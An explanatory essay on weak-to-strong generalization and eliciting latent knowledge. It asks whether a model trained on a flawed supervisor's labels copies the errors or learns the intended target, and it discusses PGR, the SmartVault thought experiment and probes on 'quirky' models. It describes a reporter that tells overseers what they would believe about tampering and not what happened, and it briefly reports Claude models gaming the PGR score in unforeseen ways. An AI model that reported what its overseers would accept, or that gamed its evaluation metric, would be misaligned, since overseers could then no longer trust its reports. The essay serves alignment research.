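# Copying a supervisor or learning what it meant: what a student model absorbs from flawed labels

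## Two things a student can learn from the same labels

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from examples labelled by a supervisor, which may be a person or another model, and supervisors make mistakes. Suppose a grader marks chemistry exam answers as correct or incorrect. The grader knows the subject reasonably well but reads fast, and tends to mark long answers correct whether or not the chemistry is right. A second model, the student, is then trained on ten thousand of these marked answers to predict the marks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, cite earlier research that found a similar bias towards wordy texts in language models acting as judges, and sometimes in human annotators.

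The student could learn either of two functions from these labels. Let f(x) be the mark that answer x deserves and g(x) the mark the grader gives it. The target is f, which the supervisor was trying to label, but the training set consists of pairs (x, g(x)) and doesn't record f(x) separately. A student that learns g is imitating the supervisor, so it predicts a pass for a long wrong answer. If the student learns f instead, it has learned the intent and will fail that answer, even though it has seen many like it pass. The two functions give the same mark on short answers and on correct long answers, and differ only on long wrong answers, where the grader errs.

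"Intent" here means only the labelling rule the supervisor was trying to apply, in this case "tick the answer if the chemistry is right". It does not include the grader's values or what the grader would like the student to do in general.

Training favours g, because the usual procedure adjusts the student until its predictions match the labels. On every item where f and g differ, a student that imitates the supervisor scores better. Surprisingly, students often learn something closer to f anyway. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a blog post, compares this to learning a subject correctly from a textbook full of typos. A reader who only considers grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, and ends up knowing roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. The grader's bias towards length is more worrying, because a student can very easily predict errors that follow the rule "long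 means correct".

### Where the question comes from

The oldest version comes from research on label noise, the gap between the labels in a dataset and the truth behind them. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, asked how an algorithm can learn from incorrect training examples. For random errors, they gave an efficient method that recovers the target rule, for one important class of logical formulas, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels are common in practice. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites studies estimating that they make up roughly 5% of real-world datasets, and lists language model outputs among the newer sources.

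Nobody in that field wants the student to keep the errors. Distillation began with nearly the opposite aim. A small student is trained to match the outputs of a large "teacher", the field's word for the supervisor, so that it can replace the teacher with a model that takes less compute to run. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fidelity from generalization, which people in the field had tended to conflate. Fidelity measures imitation, meaning how well the student matches the teacher's predictions, while generalization is how well the student predicts unseen data.

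In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had small language models label data for large ones, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The blog post of the same title calls this "reverse distillation". The team hoped the strong student would "learn the intent of the supervisor, but not to imitate its mistakes". The students usually did beat their supervisors, though they did less well than they would have with correct labels. Researchers still debate why. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) starts from the same puzzle, that the student does not merely imitate the weak model's labels even though training explicitly fits it to them.

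### Agreement, strong ceiling and performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues also supplied most of the measuring equipment. Agreement is the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer. The strong ceiling is the performance of the same student model when it trains on correct labels instead of the supervisor's. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the two:

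PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor score)

All of this happens on test items that the student has never seen. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, stresses this because a student can memorize the wrong label on one training item without picking up any of the supervisor's habits. Imitation means picking up a habit, which then shows in the student's answers to new items.

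Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no items and the supervisor gets 70 of them right. The student agrees with the supervisor on 95% of those 70, which gives it 66.5 right answers on average. On the 30 items the supervisor gets wrong, the student agrees 60% of the time, so they share 18 mistakes. The student disagrees on the other 12, and because each item has only two possible answers, it gets those 12 right. Its accuracy is therefore 66.5 + 12 = 78.5%, and its overall agreement with the supervisor is 66.5 + 18 = 84.5%.

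Suppose the same model, trained on correct labels, reaches 90%, with 4 of its 10 mistakes on the 70 items the supervisor labeled correctly and 6 on the 30 it labeled incorrectly. That is the strong ceiling, and the student's PGR is (78.5 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.425. The table compares the student with this ceiling model and two imaginary extremes.

| | Right, of the 70 the supervisor gets right | Right, of the 30 the supervisor gets wrong | Accuracy | Agreement with supervisor | PGR |
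|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 70 | 0 | 70% | 100% | 0 |
| The student | 66.5 | 12 | 78.5% | 84.5% | 0.425 |
| Ceiling model | 66 | 24 | 90% | 72% | 1 |
| Perfect knowledge of the target | 70 | 30 | 100% | 70% | 1.5 |

PGR is based on net gains. The student's 8.5-point gain over its supervisor consists of 12 points of corrections less 3.5 of new mistakes, and the ceiling model's 20-point gain consists of 24 points of corrections less 4 of new mistakes. A perfect imitator must have a PGR of zero, as both Burns and colleagues and EleutherAI point out, but a student can also score zero without being a perfect imitator. If it got 55 of the 70 items that the supervisor labelled correctly and 15 of the 30 that the supervisor labelled incorrectly, it would also have 70% accuracy and a PGR of zero, despite correcting half of the supervisor's errors and adding 15 of its own. PGR measures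 the student's overall performance, so one needs the item-by-item breakdown to see which errors it copied, corrected or added.

The bottom row shows that the "ceiling" is only how well one particular model does with correct labels. It can be well below the target, or so close to the supervisor's score that there is hardly any gap left to recover. EleutherAI set aside four datasets for the second reason, because supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored above 0.999 out of 1 on them. Researchers still use the measure despite these limits. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its Claude models could find ways to raise PGR by themselves, and reported that they made progress but also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not foreseen.

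The agreement column matters in practice because, outside an experiment, the grader's own marks are often the only ones available for testing the student. Measured against those marks, the student scores 84.5% and the ceiling model 72%, so the better model looks worse by 12.5 points, and the perfect imitator scores highest. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* similarly warns that performance measured against noisy labels can substantially overstate accuracy on clean data.

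### When a shared mistake is a copied one

The student gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor on 18 of the supervisor's 30 wrong items, or 60%, but it didn't copy all of these errors. The ceiling model was trained on none of the supervisor's labels and still gives the same wrong answer on 6 of the 30, or 20%, because some items are hard enough that both models get them wrong independently. Inherited error means the mistakes the student makes because the supervisor made them, beyond those it would make if trained on correct labels. In this example, it is the excess over 20%, which is 40 percentage points, or 12 of the 18 shared errors.

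Twelve is a minimum. The count is exactly 12 only if the student fails on all six items that the ceiling model fails on. If the student gets two of those six right, 14 of its 18 shared mistakes are ones it would have avoided with correct labels.

The baseline can be surprisingly high. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the recorded answers of pairs of finished models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched about 60% of the time, when picking among the wrong options at random would give one third. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, against a chance rate of about 13%. Models with the same developer or base architecture overlapped more, but accurate models shared many errors even when both differed. One pair, from Google and the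 company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. So even a very specific shared mistake is weak evidence of copying until somebody has checked how often the student would have made it anyway.

Overall agreement needs a similar correction, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Goel and colleagues calculate that two independent models with 90% accuracy should be expected to agree on at least 81% of items, while two with 50% accuracy should be expected to agree on at least 25%. Stanton and colleagues consider three unrelated models that score 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of items, and the middle one agrees with it on at least 70%, but this doesn't make the middle one a better copy. As a control, they suggest training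 another student in the same way from an independent teacher and measuring how well it matches the first teacher. If it matches about as well as the original student does, the agreement comes from both students being good at the task. In the 100-item example, the ceiling model serves as the control. It agrees with the supervisor on 72% of items without having learned anything from it, so 72% is a better baseline for the student's 84.5% than zero or 50%.

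### The ground between copying and correcting

On the items the supervisor got wrong, the ceiling model agrees with the supervisor 20% of the time and a perfect imitator would agree 100% of the time. The student agrees 60% of the time, halfway between the two. Most real students fall somewhere between imitating the supervisor and learning what it intended.

A halfway figure can also result from two different habits in one student. The chemistry student might ignore the grader's accidental mistakes, because they follow no pattern, and still pick up the grader's bias toward long answers. Goel and colleagues found a mixture when they paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. They sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model, which is the student model trained on correct labels, had each got them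 right. Where only the supervisor was wrong, the students were right 71.9% of the time on average and wrong on the other 28.1%. Inherited error probably accounts for much of that 28.1%, though perhaps not all of it, since two training runs of the same model never give exactly the same results.

On items where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to some knowledge in the supervisor that training on correct labels had failed to bring out in the larger model. A student that simply learned to disregard its labels would have lost this benefit, so less agreement with the supervisor is not automatically better. The aim has to be a student that disagrees with the supervisor on the items the supervisor gets wrong.

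Researchers disagree about what determines where in the range a student ends up. Some expect a capable student to copy, because imitation fits the labels better wherever the two functions differ. Burns and colleagues expect that plain training on unlimited data would end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Others think a student with broad prior training already knows the task, so even flawed labels are enough to identify it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a mathematical account of a third view, that the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. The most sceptical view is that labels alone cannot reveal intent, because a different target with the right set of errors produces exactly the same labels.

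## The case that a capable student copies its supervisor

When a supervisor makes predictable mistakes, the rule that best fits its labels makes the same mistakes. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a model learning what counts as a strawberry. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and a second person, in a control room, presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. Once, she slips on a banana peel and presses the button by accident while a scarf is on the pedestal. No fact about strawberries explains that label, so to fit it the model has to learn that a banana peel on the control-room floor makes a button press more likely.

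The button press is the last step in a chain of causes: a strawberry is on the pedestal, the person sees it, judges that it is a strawberry, and presses the button. A rule about what makes her press the button covers strawberries and also anything that goes wrong later in the chain, such as a plastic strawberry fooling her, which a rule about strawberries leaves out. The button rule therefore fits the labels at least as well as the strawberry rule, and better once she makes one mistake that the model can predict. Yudkowsky expects this to matter most for very intelligent models, because a weaker one may not understand people well enough to use the better-fitting rule.

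More data makes the advantage larger. In the example of the chemistry grader who passes long wrong answers, a student might start by assigning f, the correct marks, a probability a million times that of g, the marks the grader really gives. If it also assigns a 10% chance that any single label is a slip, whichever rule is right, then each long wrong answer with a pass mark is nine times as probable under g as under f. Seven such answers are enough to make g the more probable rule, because nine to the seventh power is about 4.8 million. If they make up 1% of the training set, about 700 labels will include seven of them.

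Enough labels like these will outweigh any fixed head start the student has, which is why Burns and colleagues expect it to imitate its supervisor perfectly in the limit.

The argument depends on errors that the student can predict. If the grader misread one answer in ten at random, the correct mark would still be the most probable mark for every answer, and a student that always gave the most probable mark would always be right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a supervisor as making "learnable mistakes" if there is a question on which the student's best guess at the truth differs from its best guess at what the supervisor will say. The paper proves that every "robustly capable" student will then give the supervisor's answer to that question instead of its own best guess. But it defines a robustly capable student as one that earns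 the highest possible expected reward, and the reward is for matching the supervisor, so much of the result follows from the definition. The theorem also applies only to a perfect student and doesn't establish how close a real one comes.

If the supervisor is itself a model and always gives the same label to the same item, each of its errors depends on the item's content, even if it looks random. With enough labels, a flexible enough student could in principle learn all of these errors.

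### Copying without a single wrong label

Even perfect labels would not settle whether a student copies its supervisor or learns what the supervisor meant. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors and mechanical devices. People don't know how to operate all this equipment, so they leave it to an AI system.

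The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video will be judged safe. But some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, so the information people need is somewhere in its internal calculations.

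Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter is the student, and the people who write the training answers are its supervisor. They can write reliable answers only for simple scenes, so the training set comes from a period when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The researchers hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI takes over and people can no longer check.

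To work out what the reporter might learn, the three assume that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The people's network has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Two quite different reporters could come out of training:

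- The **direct translator** looks through the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts its position into the terms people use. It reports what the predictor has worked out.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them. It reports what people would believe.

If a robber visibly takes the diamond, the direct translator and the human simulator both answer that it is gone. If the robber first tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, the direct translator still answers that it is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

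Now suppose every training label is correct. In a simple scene, what happened is also what a careful person would conclude, so the two reporters give the same answers on the whole training set and have exactly the same loss. They differ only on scenes with hidden tampering, which people left out because they couldn't label them. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they consider this enough reason to look for a better method.

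Harder training scenes only partly help. Suppose a person operates the vault, secretly tampers with the camera and then writes the label. The camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, and the operator uses number 9, but a person watching the video checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the viewer gets this scene wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so training favours the translator. But training equally favours a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

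Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, "this code is correct" and "the engineer would call this code correct" fit them equally well. The two give different answers for code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. According to the theorem, a training method that doesn't favour any one of several equally successful students may produce one that predicts the supervisor's verdict, as long as the supervisor would make mistakes outside the training set. Showing that this may happen is much weaker than the guarantee in their theorem about learnable mistakes. The result also doesn't cover a training method that favours the honest student for some other reason.

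### How many mistakes are too many

Most of *Eliciting latent knowledge* assumes that the labels are correct, but one appendix deals with mistaken ones. It starts with the same point as Yudkowsky, that the human simulator could copy any systematic error and so achieve a lower loss than the direct translator. In that sense, the labels must contain no systematic errors.

The appendix then relaxes the assumption of perfect labels. If something about the training method favoured the translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with a few mistakes. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data is needed to learn the translator. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is safe, but if it takes a billion, the rate has to be around one in a billion. The estimated real-world error rate is about 5%, or 500 wrong labels in every 10,000, though only the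 systematic errors count here.

Christiano and colleagues propose several ways to get closer to such rates. One is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is clearly worse than some alternative, so that arbitrary choices and borderline cases stop counting as errors. Another is to have a second AI point out how the person might be wrong, and to drop the label if this leaves the person unsure. They would also look for the few examples with an outsized influence on the reporter and recheck or discard them. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with mistaken labels, but Christiano and colleagues consider these the more tractable problem and think that the tie between two equally good reporters may be more fundamental.

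That seems optimistic for ordinary datasets. These measures suit a project that can put a lot of effort into each label. The first only removes doubtful judgments, so it wouldn't help with a chemistry grader who marks long wrong answers correct with complete confidence. A second AI might catch those errors if it knew more chemistry than the grader and the grader accepted its corrections.

### Why the simulator may be simpler

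When two rules fit the labels equally well, one common way to favour one of them is a regularizer, a training penalty based on something other than how well the student fits the labels. The obvious choice is to penalise complexity. At first sight this should favour the direct translator, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor's network.

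The size of the simulator depends only on people, while the size of the translator also depends on the predictor. Suppose the predictor thinks in terms of low-level physics and somebody asks how many people are in the room. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects, and finally people. Each additional layer makes the translator larger without changing the size of the simulator.

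Christiano and colleagues work through a more exact case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The imaginary people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain these numbers with a short list of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A simulator only has to store how people expect the objects to behave, so its complexity grows more slowly. If the patterns are big enough, the simulator is simpler.

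After publishing this, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main types of proposal. One prize-winning proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. For example, a robber might attempt ten thefts, each time putting up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up the first time, and the time halves with each further attempt. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can notice. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. A human simulator reports the theft nine times and then says that the diamond is safe, an abrupt change that the penalty is meant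 to catch.

"A little" is hard to measure. The most direct way is to compare the predictor's internal states, but these may not change smoothly with the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters the list but greatly changes what it describes. The direct translator's answers would then change sharply too, while a simulator's might change less. The penalty might still work with the predictors people actually build, but nobody can rely on it without knowing how the predictor stores what it knows.

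Christiano and colleagues have more hope for a penalty on computing time. The predictor has already computed what happened, and a direct translator can reuse that work, whereas a simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning from scratch. They could still construct cases where the training questions require such easy human reasoning that the simulator is faster. But they could not rule out that cleverly chosen questions would make the translator reliably faster.

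### People may be easier to copy than small models

A simulator can sometimes build on an existing model of people. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a forerunner of the SmartVault analysis, notes that a model could naturally learn to predict how a person would answer, especially if its main task already involves predicting people. Pretraining a language model is largely such a task, because the model learns to continue text that people have written.

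Burns and colleagues worry that future models may copy their supervisors more readily than the students in their experiments did, a problem they call "imitation saliency". Salience is how readily training brings out a concept that the student already represents. Their students had no particular reason to have learned what a small language model gets wrong, so they had to pick up the supervisor's habits from the labels alone. A future model with human supervisors would have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including people's misconceptions and careless judgments, and might already represent what a hurried grader lets through. A few labels could then be enough to bring out "what the grader would say", much as they might bring out "what is correct".

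If so, experiments with small models as supervisors make copying look rarer than it will be. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, including their finding that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors. They suggest checking whether the results are similar when people at about a third-grade level supervise the strongest models. The blog post that compared flawed labels to a textbook full of typos adds that a model supervisor can also be easy to copy if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of that model's output.

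The worry that a capable student will copy its supervisor is plausible, but the same capability could lead it to learn the correct answers instead. A model trained on enough text to predict a hurried grader's marks has probably also learned enough chemistry to detect the grader's mistakes. Both the mark the grader would give and the correct one would be salient to the model, and the argument doesn't show which of them training would bring out.

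### Where the argument can fail

The unlimited-data argument assumes that the student can represent the supervisor's rule. Being more capable than the supervisor doesn't guarantee this, as the blog post shows with a coin-flip example. A supervisor gives a probability of one half to each of two hypotheses, that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. It labels a long series of flips by drawing each label separately, so the labels are something like heads, tails, tails, heads, tails. The student has both of these hypotheses and any number of others, but it may lack the hypothesis of a fair coin. Without that hypothesis, it can't match the labels, because they come from a mixture of the supervisor's two hypotheses rather than from either one alone.

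The example depends on drawing each label separately. A supervisor that stuck to one hypothesis would produce all heads or all tails, and the student could match either. The example is still relevant, because labelling a dataset item by item is closer to drawing each label separately. But it is limited, because a student that can't copy its supervisor exactly might still make just as many errors of its own. The post also expects the obstacle to copying to disappear as the gap between the two models grows, so that a strong enough student with enough labels ends up copying its supervisor.

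As a remedy, the post proposes treating the labels as "virtual evidence". Ordinary Bayesian updating treats each label as certain and rules out every hypothesis that contradicts it. Virtual evidence only multiplies the odds by a chosen factor. For example, doubling odds of 2 to 1 gives 4 to 1, which raises the probability from two thirds to four fifths. This slows copying but doesn't prevent it, because twenty doublings multiply the odds by about a million. So the post also limits the supervisor's total influence by making each further label count for less. If the first label multiplies the odds by 2, and each later label multiplies them by the square root of the previous factor, all the labels combined can never multiply the odds by more than 4.

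With that limit, the chemistry student that started at a million to one in favour of the correct marks would stay near those odds however many long wrong answers the grader passed. But a student that started with the wrong idea would also keep it, because the limit applies to good labels as much as bad ones. Someone also has to decide in advance how much the supervisor's evidence can count in total. The post leaves the formal details open and reports no experiments.

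The unlimited-data argument also doesn't show how quickly a student would learn to copy its supervisor. The figure of 700 labels came from a student that had both rules from the start and weighed them by Bayes' rule. Real students learn through many small adjustments, and may have to build a model of the supervisor's habits before they can follow them. Burns and colleagues trained their students on limited data for a few passes, so training could have ended well before copying was complete.

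The case for the human simulator has a different gap, which is that it doesn't estimate how often ordinary training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training and a "breaker" looks for a situation where it would fail. The breaker needs only one consistent situation to win, however unlikely it is. This is a sensible standard for people who want a method that works however capable models become. They even call it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer the hard ones honestly. The nearest thing to a probability in their report is Christiano's guess of perhaps 50% that some training method can solve the problem even in the worst case.

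## The case that labels point to what the student already knows

How often ordinary training produces a student that copies its supervisor probably depends on what the student already knew. A large language model that has read marked exam papers and chemistry textbooks may be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one before it sees any of the grader's marks. If so, the marks only have to show it which of its existing judgments to report, such as whether the chemistry is right or whether the spelling is good, without teaching it any chemistry.

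Selecting a concept the student already knows takes much less information than teaching it a new one. Suppose the student represents a thousand unrelated yes-or-no concepts, one of which is the target. The supervisor labels 500 answers and gets 30% of them wrong at random. The target matches about 350 of the labels, while a typical unrelated concept matches about 250 and the closest of the other 999 matches only about 286. The target is therefore easy to pick out, even though about 150 labels are wrong.

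This works only if the student already represents the target and no equally available concept fits the labels better. "What this grader would pass" matches all 500 labels, so if the student has that concept ready too, training will select it instead. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description, the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rough heuristics than for the correct answers, but the student starts with a higher prior on the correct answers. That prior plays the same role as the million-to-one odds in the earlier chemistry example, and only experiments can show whether real students have it.

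### GPT-4 and its much smaller supervisors

Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model that can write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked, so a supervisor only needs to bring that knowledge out. In 2023 they tested this idea on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

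The researchers first finetuned (trained further) a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of a dataset. This model became the supervisor and labelled the other half. They then finetuned a larger model on the supervisor's labels, and used a second copy of the larger model to measure the strong ceiling. The wrong labels were therefore the natural mistakes of a less capable model, rather than errors the researchers had planted.

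The team used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets, on topics such as science, ethical judgments and the sentiment of tweets, which the team converted to yes-or-no questions. The second was finding the best next move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred, so that developers can use its predictions to train the chatbot. For this the team used OpenAI's own ChatGPT data.

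Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the amount varied widely by task. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even for the widest gaps between student and supervisor, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. On reward modelling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

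In chess, some students with very weak supervisors ended up worse than the same model without finetuning. This is also awkward for the pointing view, because labels that merely pointed badly might have failed to help, but these made the students worse at something they could already do.

### Making the target easier to find

If labels select a concept the student already has, a handful should sometimes be enough. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of the language tasks by putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, without finetuning. Small models did badly, but for the largest ones five examples were competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks. Five examples are too few to teach a model to judge science answers, so the ability must have been there already. Wrong labels still did some damage, since five examples labelled by a weak supervisor worked less well than five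 correct ones.

The team next tried to raise the salience of the target directly. Before training on the supervisor's labels, they finetuned the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and replies, without using the raters' preferences. This raised PGR on reward modelling by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. The text included the replies that raters ranked worst, so it didn't obviously reveal the preferences. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, and the student may have learned from them what a good reply looks like.

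Burns and colleagues also examined the student's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict an answer from a weighted sum of these numbers. They trained all of the following on correct labels, except where weak labels are noted in the table, and averaged accuracy over a subset of the language tasks.

| What they trained | Accuracy |
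|---|---|
| Probe on the original pretrained model | 72% |
| Probe on the model after finetuning it on weak labels | 78% |
| The whole model | 82% |

Finetuning on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, closing 60% of the gap between the first and third rows. The probe in the second row also did noticeably better than the finetuned student's own answers. These results support the claim that weak labels bring out the right concept, but they also mean that the student's activations held information about the correct answers that its own answers didn't reflect. Extracting that information took a probe trained on correct labels, which aren't available when the supervisor is the only source of labels.

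### How much pretraining it takes

The pointing view predicts that labels will have nothing to point to in a student with too little pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on copies of two open models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each copy on reward-modelling data about helpfulness and harmlessness, labelled by a supervisor with about a billion parameters. The earliest 15 or so copies of Pythia failed to beat the supervisor. Later copies beat it, and the improvement eventually levelled off short of perfect accuracy.

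The more accurately a linear probe could read the target from a copy before this training, the better the student generally did afterwards. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the student's performance. In general, it predicted success better than the usual measure of pretraining progress, which is how well a model predicts text. Part of this relationship comes from the design, though, because Yao and colleagues froze the pretrained model and trained only a linear layer on top, so their student was itself a kind of probe.

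They also give a mathematical account. The target is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the supervisor's labels come from a somewhat different direction. In their setting, a student that starts from a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels, because noise drowns out the signal. If pretraining has placed the student close enough to the target, training on the supervisor's labels keeps it close with high probability. The proof covers starting points within roughly 0.6 to 6 degrees of the target, depending on the network's activation function, although in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees. But the proof guarantees only that the student stays inside this region, so the student ends up closer to the target than a supervisor outside the region but isn't guaranteed to improve on one inside it.

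Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result closer to the idea of selection. In their model of a two-layer network, each input is a list of d numbers. Pretraining has narrowed the feature the student needs to a much smaller space of s dimensions, but the student still has to find the right direction within that space. If nearly all of its training inputs come from the smaller space, it can do so with roughly s^(3/2) labels from a weak supervisor. For d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

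So partial knowledge can make learning from a weak supervisor very efficient, at least in this simplified setting. But the theorem requires the supervisor to be quite accurate already, and it guarantees the student no better precision than the supervisor's own, so it doesn't show that the supervisor's errors cancel out.

### Right answers inside models that give wrong ones

The most direct evidence that flawed training can leave knowledge intact comes from models deliberately taught to make mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error if it contained the name Bob. On addition, for example, Bob's labels mark a sum as true only if its first digit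 is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 68 is labeled false and 23 + 45 = 78 is labeled true.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations in Alice's contexts and applied them in Bob's. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer was also what the model was about to say, so a probe could have learned either. The two differ in Bob's contexts, where probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer while the model gave Bob's.

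Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. Following Bob's labels would give 0.53, and a probe with correct labels in Alice's contexts reached 0.87. The best type of probe reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

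The choice of layer mattered a lot, since probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Finding the correct answers in these models was also much harder and less reliable without labels. Two methods that search for a true-or-false direction without labels each recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's.

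Unlike an ordinary student, quirky models had correct labels for Alice in their training data, which rewarded them for keeping the right answers and separating them from Bob's. The chemistry student is trained only on the grader's marks, and its prompt doesn't indicate when the grader is being careless. The experiment shows that a model can learn to give systematic errors without losing the correct answers, but not that a model trained only on flawed labels would also keep them.

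Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) followed up on this work in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on these datasets, with 16 names that behaved like Alice and 16 that behaved like Bob. The models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to answer differently for the Bob-like names. In five of the combinations of model and dataset, performance on held-out questions got substantially worse before the model had learned any of Bob's behaviour. One would expect this if the correct rule is more salient than the faulty one. But the correct rule had an advantage, because Bob's labels are also correct on some of the questions, so those questions are further evidence for it.

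Johnston and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether activations show when a model has switched to Bob's rule. In the original study, a detector fitted only to Alice's easy questions had distinguished Bob's rule from Alice's very well, with an AUROC of about 0.95. With additional names, detection got worse or did not improve on every dataset but one, which suggests that the earlier detectors had partly been detecting the name. For Llama, average detection scores were below 0.8 on everything except arithmetic, and many were close to chance. So even when the activations contain the correct answer, it may be hard to tell whether the model is using it.

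### Knowing an answer and giving it

Knowledge that only a probe can read is not much use to somebody who relies on the student's output. All the quirky models that learned what they were trained to do gave Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, so a grader who asked one of them a question there would get a wrong answer. In that sense, these models are also evidence for copying.

Finished models show a similar gap between what they know and what they answer, even without planted errors. In a test from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a model chooses between a correct candidate and a distractor. Two separate questions check whether it knows the fact that rules out the distractor and the fact that fits the correct candidate. One version of Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose wrongly on 19% of those. About 61% of all its mistakes came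 on items where it knew both facts. Across the models, at most 5.5% of errors came on items where the model knew neither fact.

This weakens the common inference that if the model knows the relevant facts, the labels only need to select the right concept. The chemistry student might know every fact in an exam answer and still fail to combine them to judge whether the answer is right. Training would then have to teach it to combine them, and wrong labels could do more harm in that case.

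### Whether the students had already seen the tasks

Burns and colleagues raise another problem with their own results, which they call pretraining leakage. Their students had been pretrained on text written by people who could do the tasks. Simple science questions like those in one dataset almost certainly appeared in that text in some form, perhaps with answers. The chess games in the pretraining data were all played by fairly strong players. Bringing out an ability that people demonstrated thousands of times in the pretraining data may be much easier than bringing out one that the model developed by itself, and the second is what would matter for a model that knows things no person knows.

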